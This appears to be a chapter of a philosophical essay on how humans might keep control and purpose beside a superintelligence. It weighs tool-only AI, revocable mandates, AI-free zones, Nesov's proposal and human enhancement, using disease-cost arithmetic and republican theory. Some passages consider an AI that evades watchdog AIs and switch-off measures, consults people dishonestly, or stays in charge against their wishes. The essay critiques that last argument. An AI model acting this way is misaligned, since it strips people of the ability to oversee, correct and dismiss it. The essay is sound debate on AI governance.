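A mayor who wants to keep her judgement in practice could make ten of her hundred decisions each year without the AI. A society could likewise reserve certain decisions for people, even where a superintelligence would decide better. To keep control, people could also build AI only as a tool, give it powers that they can take back, set aside places where nobody gets its help, or try to become as capable as the AI. Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the discussion forum LessWrong, proposes a superintelligence that acts on what people would have decided without it.

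| Proposal | Who decides what | Who enforces it | What it could save |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only as a tool | People choose the aims and approve the plans | Governments, by banning AI agents everywhere | Control, and part of the achievement |
| Delegation that people can take back | AI decides until people end its mandate | Parliaments, courts and whoever can switch the AI off | A share in collective control |
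| Places without AI help | The people inside run their own lives | The AI, or human guards at the boundary | Effort, achievement and being needed, for those inside |
| Acting on what people would have decided | People decide, in lives the AI imagines | The AI | Control, in a thin sense |
| Raising human abilities | People decide as well as the AI would | Governments, by making the technology available to all | Control and achievement |

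### What a reserved discovery costs

Suppose a disease kills 50,000 people a year. A superintelligence would cure it in one year, while human researchers working without AI would take eleven. If the discovery were reserved for people, the disease would last ten more years and 500,000 more people would die. If 10,000 researchers shared the work, they would gain ten more years of work each, or 100,000 in total, and five patients would die for each of those years. Hurka and Bradford may be right that difficult work is good in itself, but it's hard to believe a year of it is worth five lives.

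The researchers could have the difficulty without the deaths. The AI could cure the disease, and they could then look for a cure themselves without reading its paper. But by then their patients would be well. The patients need the researchers only if they would otherwise go without a cure, so a rule that restores the need also brings back the deaths. (Some things people want only from a particular person, such as a friend's wedding speech, but nobody has to reserve those.)

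A climber who refuses help from machines is in a different position, because she is risking her own life. The ban on engines in chess is easy to defend for a similar reason, since the players bear its consequences.

Perhaps the public could agree in advance to accept the risk of reserving medical research for humans. In a country of 500 million people who are all equally likely to get the disease, ten more years of it give each person a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Some mountaineers take bigger risks for fun, so a majority might conceivably vote to reserve the research for humans. But the people who voted against it would face the same risk, and so would children. Someone who voted in favour might also bitterly regret it after falling ill.

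Reserving a decision for humans needs little defence if only the people who choose to do so lose anything by it, or if neither option is better, as when a town chooses between a swimming pool and a theatre. If other people lose something, supporters have to show that those people also gain enough to make up for it.

### Tools instead of agents

An AI agent pursues a goal over time through its own actions, while a tool answers when someone asks and people decide what to do with the answer. Researchers might ask an AI which molecules to test, choose among its suggestions and run the trials themselves. If they found the cure in four years this way, 150,000 people would die because of the rule instead of 500,000, and the researchers would have done part of the work.

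Tools and agents are hard to keep separate. *Four visions of Transformative AI success* compares the futures that people working on advanced AI hope for, one of which it calls "helper AIs". It argues that no sharp line separates these helpers from fully autonomous AIs, because the less people understand what their helpers are doing, the less control they have. A minister who approves a 4,000-step plan after following thirty of the steps is in much the same position as a mayor who signs everything.

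Governments would have to ban agents everywhere, including in the countries with the most to gain from cheating, because of competition, which the essay describes as a race to the bottom. A cautious version of the proposal would develop AI only while it complements people's work and obeys them, then stop until somebody could prove that a more powerful system shared humanity's aims. But nobody knows in advance when to stop, and people might find out only after they had gone too far.

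If the ban held, though, it would protect human control better than anything else in the table, because no superintelligent agent would exist to take it away.

### Delegation that people can take back

The shop owner with an accountant keeps control because she can hire someone else. People can also keep control by setting terms in advance. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) gives an example from Pettit, in which a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes her promise not to return it until 24 hours after he asks. If he asks for it at midnight and she refuses, she interferes with his choice, but on terms he set. If she kept the key only because she thought it best for him, she would dominate him, even though she meant well.

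A society could give AI power on terms like the man's. It might let an AI run the health service for five years, after which the mandate would lapse unless parliament renewed it. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* proposes making new arrangements for global governance explicitly temporary. It also proposes delaying decisions about how to govern space, which makes sense because some decisions can't be reversed once a mandate ends. Parliament could dismiss an AI that had sent ships to settle another galaxy, but it might be unable to call the ships back.

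Patients lose nothing under this arrangement, since the AI cures the disease in its first year. But the AI also does all the work, so people keep a share in collective control and lose most of the other things on the list of possible losses.

In practice, people keep the power to dismiss an AI only if they could manage without it. The mayor whose score had fallen from 70 to 55 could dismiss her adviser, but her town would suffer badly. If she was still at 70 and made ten randomly chosen decisions a year to keep in practice, she would get two or three more of them wrong than the AI would. She could get some of the practice without the extra mistakes by writing down her answer before looking at the AI's, much as pilots train in simulators, though people may take less care when nothing depends on the answer.

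### Places without AI help

Bostrom mentions in passing that a solved world might contain zones where utopia doesn't apply. Scott Alexander, in his review for Astral Codex Ten, says these are the only sentences in the book he liked without reservation, and works out what such zones might involve.

A climber on Everest might feel that the climb counts only if she could really die. If she fell into a crevasse, tiny robots would carry her home in an ordinary part of the solved world, but not in the zone. She might change her mind as she lay dying, so Alexander suggests agreeing on a safe word beforehand. He finds it hard to say whether the law should also allow zones with no safe word.

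Alexander imagines an archipelago of places with different amounts of utopia, which people could move between. Some zones would take away knowledge as well as help. People who regretted learning whether God exists could have the answer erased and their intelligence lowered so they couldn't work it out again. Weightlifters could live where nobody understood genetics and everyone had a randomly chosen body. Farmers in a village modelled on the Amish could go hungry if the corn failed. Someone could spend a century as Napoleon, with no memory of any other life.

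People in the farming village need each other's help in a way that players of a game don't. If a neighbour's barn burns down in October, she needs help to get through the winter, and nobody outside the village will provide it. The villagers chose to live where such needs arise, but they don't have to invent them, as Ana invented one for Ben. The people who bear the hardship are also the ones who chose it, as long as they are adults who could leave.

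The villagers' children haven't chosen anything. If a six-year-old in the village gets appendicitis, she may die for her parents' way of life unless the AI saves her. Nearly everyone would want the AI to save her, but then the village isn't quite free of AI help. Consent is also doubtful for the man living as Napoleon, since he can't use a safe word he has forgotten. And if the other people in his France are only simulated, he is back in Nozick's experience machine.

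People living in zones would have little say over anything outside them. They could govern themselves, but somebody else would decide where the boundaries ran and whether to rescue the children inside. Control over society as a whole depends on who makes those rules.

### Acting on what people would have decided

Nesov denies that people would become unnecessary. In *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, he compares a superintelligence to the laws of physics. Physics carries out everything a person does and may fix it in advance, but according to compatibilism, the person still decides. Similarly, a superintelligence could know what a person will decide and carry out the decision for them, and the decision would still be theirs.

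But it could also change her. She might come to want very different things depending on whom she met, and a superintelligence could lead her to want almost anything. Nesov's solution is to consider every life she could lead except those in which something rewrites her brain. Some of the remaining lives contain no superintelligence and no brilliant swindlers, and in others she gets slightly better at thinking, by harmless means.

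Suppose a superintelligence needs to know whether a woman wants to live for a thousand years. In one possible life she decides after her father's death, in another after joining a convent. Under Nesov's proposal, her decisions across all these lives together count as her legitimate decision, and the superintelligence acts on it. Nesov leaves the details open, including how to combine the lives, but wants her own decisions within them to settle most of those details too.

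The superintelligence can't make a person's decisions for them, because too much help would spoil the lives it was consulting. Nesov infers that people will always be needed to work out what they would decide.

His proposal is meant to serve the same purpose as an older one. In 2004 Yudkowsky suggested that an AI should pursue what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster. On one pessimistic view, a future with a superintelligence can be good only if the AI does this, but people strive for control so persistently that what they want must include staying in charge. Even a peaceful takeover that made everyone healthy and rich would then not give them what they want. People may want to stay in charge, but this doesn't follow from their striving, because they also seek control in order to get health and wealth.

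Nesov's proposal gives people great influence but leaves those living physical lives very little to do. People make the decisions in lives that a superintelligence imagines, and Nesov accepts that they might exist only there, although they could ask for a more solid existence. A commenter objected that people who defer to AI would fail to develop skills such as self-control. Nesov replied that he was only disputing the claim that people naturally become unnecessary, which doesn't answer the objection. If a man sleeps through an election while a perfect model of him works out his vote, the vote may reflect what he wants, but it's doubtful that he has done anything.

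The proposal also relies on the superintelligence to consult these lives honestly, because nobody else could check. Nesov grants that it might ignore people altogether, and compares this to an asteroid strike. He claims only that being less intelligent doesn't inevitably lead to being ignored.

### Becoming as capable as the machines

Danaher's *Enhancement* begins with human limits, such as the narrow range of what people can see and hear and the small number of variables they can consider at once. If a superintelligence makes better decisions because it is cleverer, people might keep making their own decisions by becoming cleverer themselves.

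Danaher used to recommend that people work with machines instead of competing against them, and develop technologies that add to human abilities before ones that replace them. People could then go on making discoveries and helping others, and still have most of the benefits of technology. He now has doubts, because the technologies that add to human abilities might arrive too late or never. If they succeeded completely, they might also draw people back into work, which he thinks people should be glad to escape.

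The second reason won't trouble anyone who thinks people lose something when nobody needs them. The first is more serious, though a superintelligence might be able to develop the technology much faster than people could. It could also cure the disease first, so no patient would have to wait for cleverer researchers.

Enhancement would give people back more than the other proposals could, because enhanced people could judge the AI's plans and perhaps resist them. They would have to keep improving for as long as the machines did. But equal ability wouldn't make them needed. If a surgeon operated exactly as well as the AI, her patients would do just as well without her, because there would be enough machines to treat them all.

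### Control by permission

Unless people ban AI agents or catch up with them, humans would keep the decisions reserved for them only as long as the superintelligence allowed it.

The republican argument about the kindly master applies to such a licence. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, write that a kindly master's slaves can use their freedoms "only with the permission of the master". Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, holds that any degree of domination takes away some freedom. Sparrow sees some merit in having people choose the aims while AI, as "executive rather than legislature", finds the best means, but he thinks the AI would still be their master.

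But perhaps everyone already lives by other people's permission. Simpson asks readers to imagine a Dalit, a member of the caste once called Untouchable, drawing water from a village well. He could fight off any one attacker, but not several together. Everyone in the village has come to reject the caste system, so he draws his water without fear. The villagers could still combine against him, and only their convictions stop them. By Pettit's standard he is unfree, and so is everyone else, including presidents and generals. Simpson concludes that freedom has to depend partly on other people's virtue. If so, it might also depend on a superintelligence's virtue.

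Lovett and Pettit think Simpson's argument fails. They distinguish agents with an enduring will, such as a person or a company, from people who merely join forces for a limited purpose, as in a consumer boycott. This distinction may resolve the case of the man at the well, but it strengthens the case against the superintelligence, which would be a single agent with a very enduring will. The two cases also differ in practice, because several villagers would have to turn against the man at once and others might defend him, while nobody could defend people against a single all-powerful AI that turned against them.

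The history of Magna Carta suggests how a licence can become a right. King John granted the charter to his rebellious barons in June 1215, and by the end of August he had persuaded the pope to annul it. His son reissued it in 1225 in return for a tax. The charter lasted largely because later kings needed things that their subjects could refuse. People would have no such bargaining power with a superintelligence that did all the work itself, because it would need nothing from them.

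The best reply to the objection is that a licence can still be worth a lot. A girl who borrows her mother's car still decides where to drive and gives her friends a lift, even though her mother could demand the keys back. If a town is allowed to decide what to build and chooses a theatre, its residents argue about it, build it and live with the result, and they can later turn it into a swimming pool. They have what they need for real control over the decisions reserved for them, but not over whether those decisions stay reserved.

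Protection is also a matter of degree. Lovett and Pettit accept that nobody can have total protection, and ask only for enough protection that people have no reason to fear or defer to anyone. The licence would be harder to withdraw if several AIs watched one another, or if people could physically switch off the computers. How much harder depends on whether a superintelligence could get round these safeguards, and Sparrow notes that writers on the subject usually assume it could.

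### Decisions kept for the sake of deciding

Suppose a superintelligence knows the best speed limit for every road but lets parliament set the limits so that people will have something to decide. Parliament's debate then looks like one of Suits's games.

A debate over speed limits isn't a game by Danaher's definition, because games are trivial and speed limits affect how many people die. But those stakes make the debate harder to justify. The more that depends on it, the less it resembles a game, and the more other people stand to lose for the sake of the participants' sense of purpose.

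Some reserved decisions escape this difficulty because they have a practical purpose beyond giving people something to do. People might make these decisions to stay capable of replacing the AI. A fire drill has a similar purpose, and people don't consider it a game just because there is no fire. This reason would disappear if people could be certain that the AI would never go wrong, but they might have no way to be certain of that, even if it never does.

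Other decisions only count if the people involved make them. An AI may know that a man will say yes when his girlfriend proposes, but they aren't engaged until he says it. An AI could also draft a country's apology for an old injustice, or predict how two towns will vote on a promise to help each other after floods, but it couldn't apologise or promise for them. The choice between the theatre and the swimming pool is partly like this, because the residents may not have a preference for an AI to discover until they have argued about it.

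### Whether people are fit to decide

Some people think it would be a mistake to reserve important decisions for humans. They argue that people have never been fit to run the world and never will be, unless they change so much that the word "human" no longer suits them. A parent who takes glass away from a toddler knows from experience that the child will grow up, but there is much less evidence that adults will ever become wise enough to be trusted with everything. Courts and governments already restrain adults, and most people are safer for it. They conclude that a superintelligence that cared about people would stay in charge.

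One reply is that flawed humans would have to choose and build this ruler, and might do that badly too. This is a good reply in practice, but it doesn't apply if the AI really is safe and well-meaning. Another reply is that people might become wiser if the AI kept them from disaster and withdrew as they improved. But the AI would have to judge when they were ready, and if it never decided they were, they would remain dependent on it.

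The comparison with children also overlooks that adults' right to run their own lives doesn't depend on how well they do it. A surgeon isn't allowed to operate on a competent man who refuses, even if he is wrong to refuse and will die. Luck, who also thinks adults differ from children here, says a good AI would have to weigh the harm it prevented against the freedom it took away. He thinks it would be wrong to stop a parent who scolds a child slightly too harshly, but right to stop one who burns the child with a cigarette.

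So adults may well be entitled to make their own mistakes, and an AI that respected them would let them make many. But it doesn't follow that they may make mistakes that harm other people. The 500,000 patients didn't choose to leave their cure to human researchers. Nor is a bad hospital budget purely the mistake of the town's voters who chose it, when some of the people who die voted against it or were too young to vote.

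A town could avoid part of this problem by letting people opt out. It could keep a hospital where human doctors made all the decisions, as long as an ambulance would take anyone who asked, and any child who needed it, to a hospital run by the AI.
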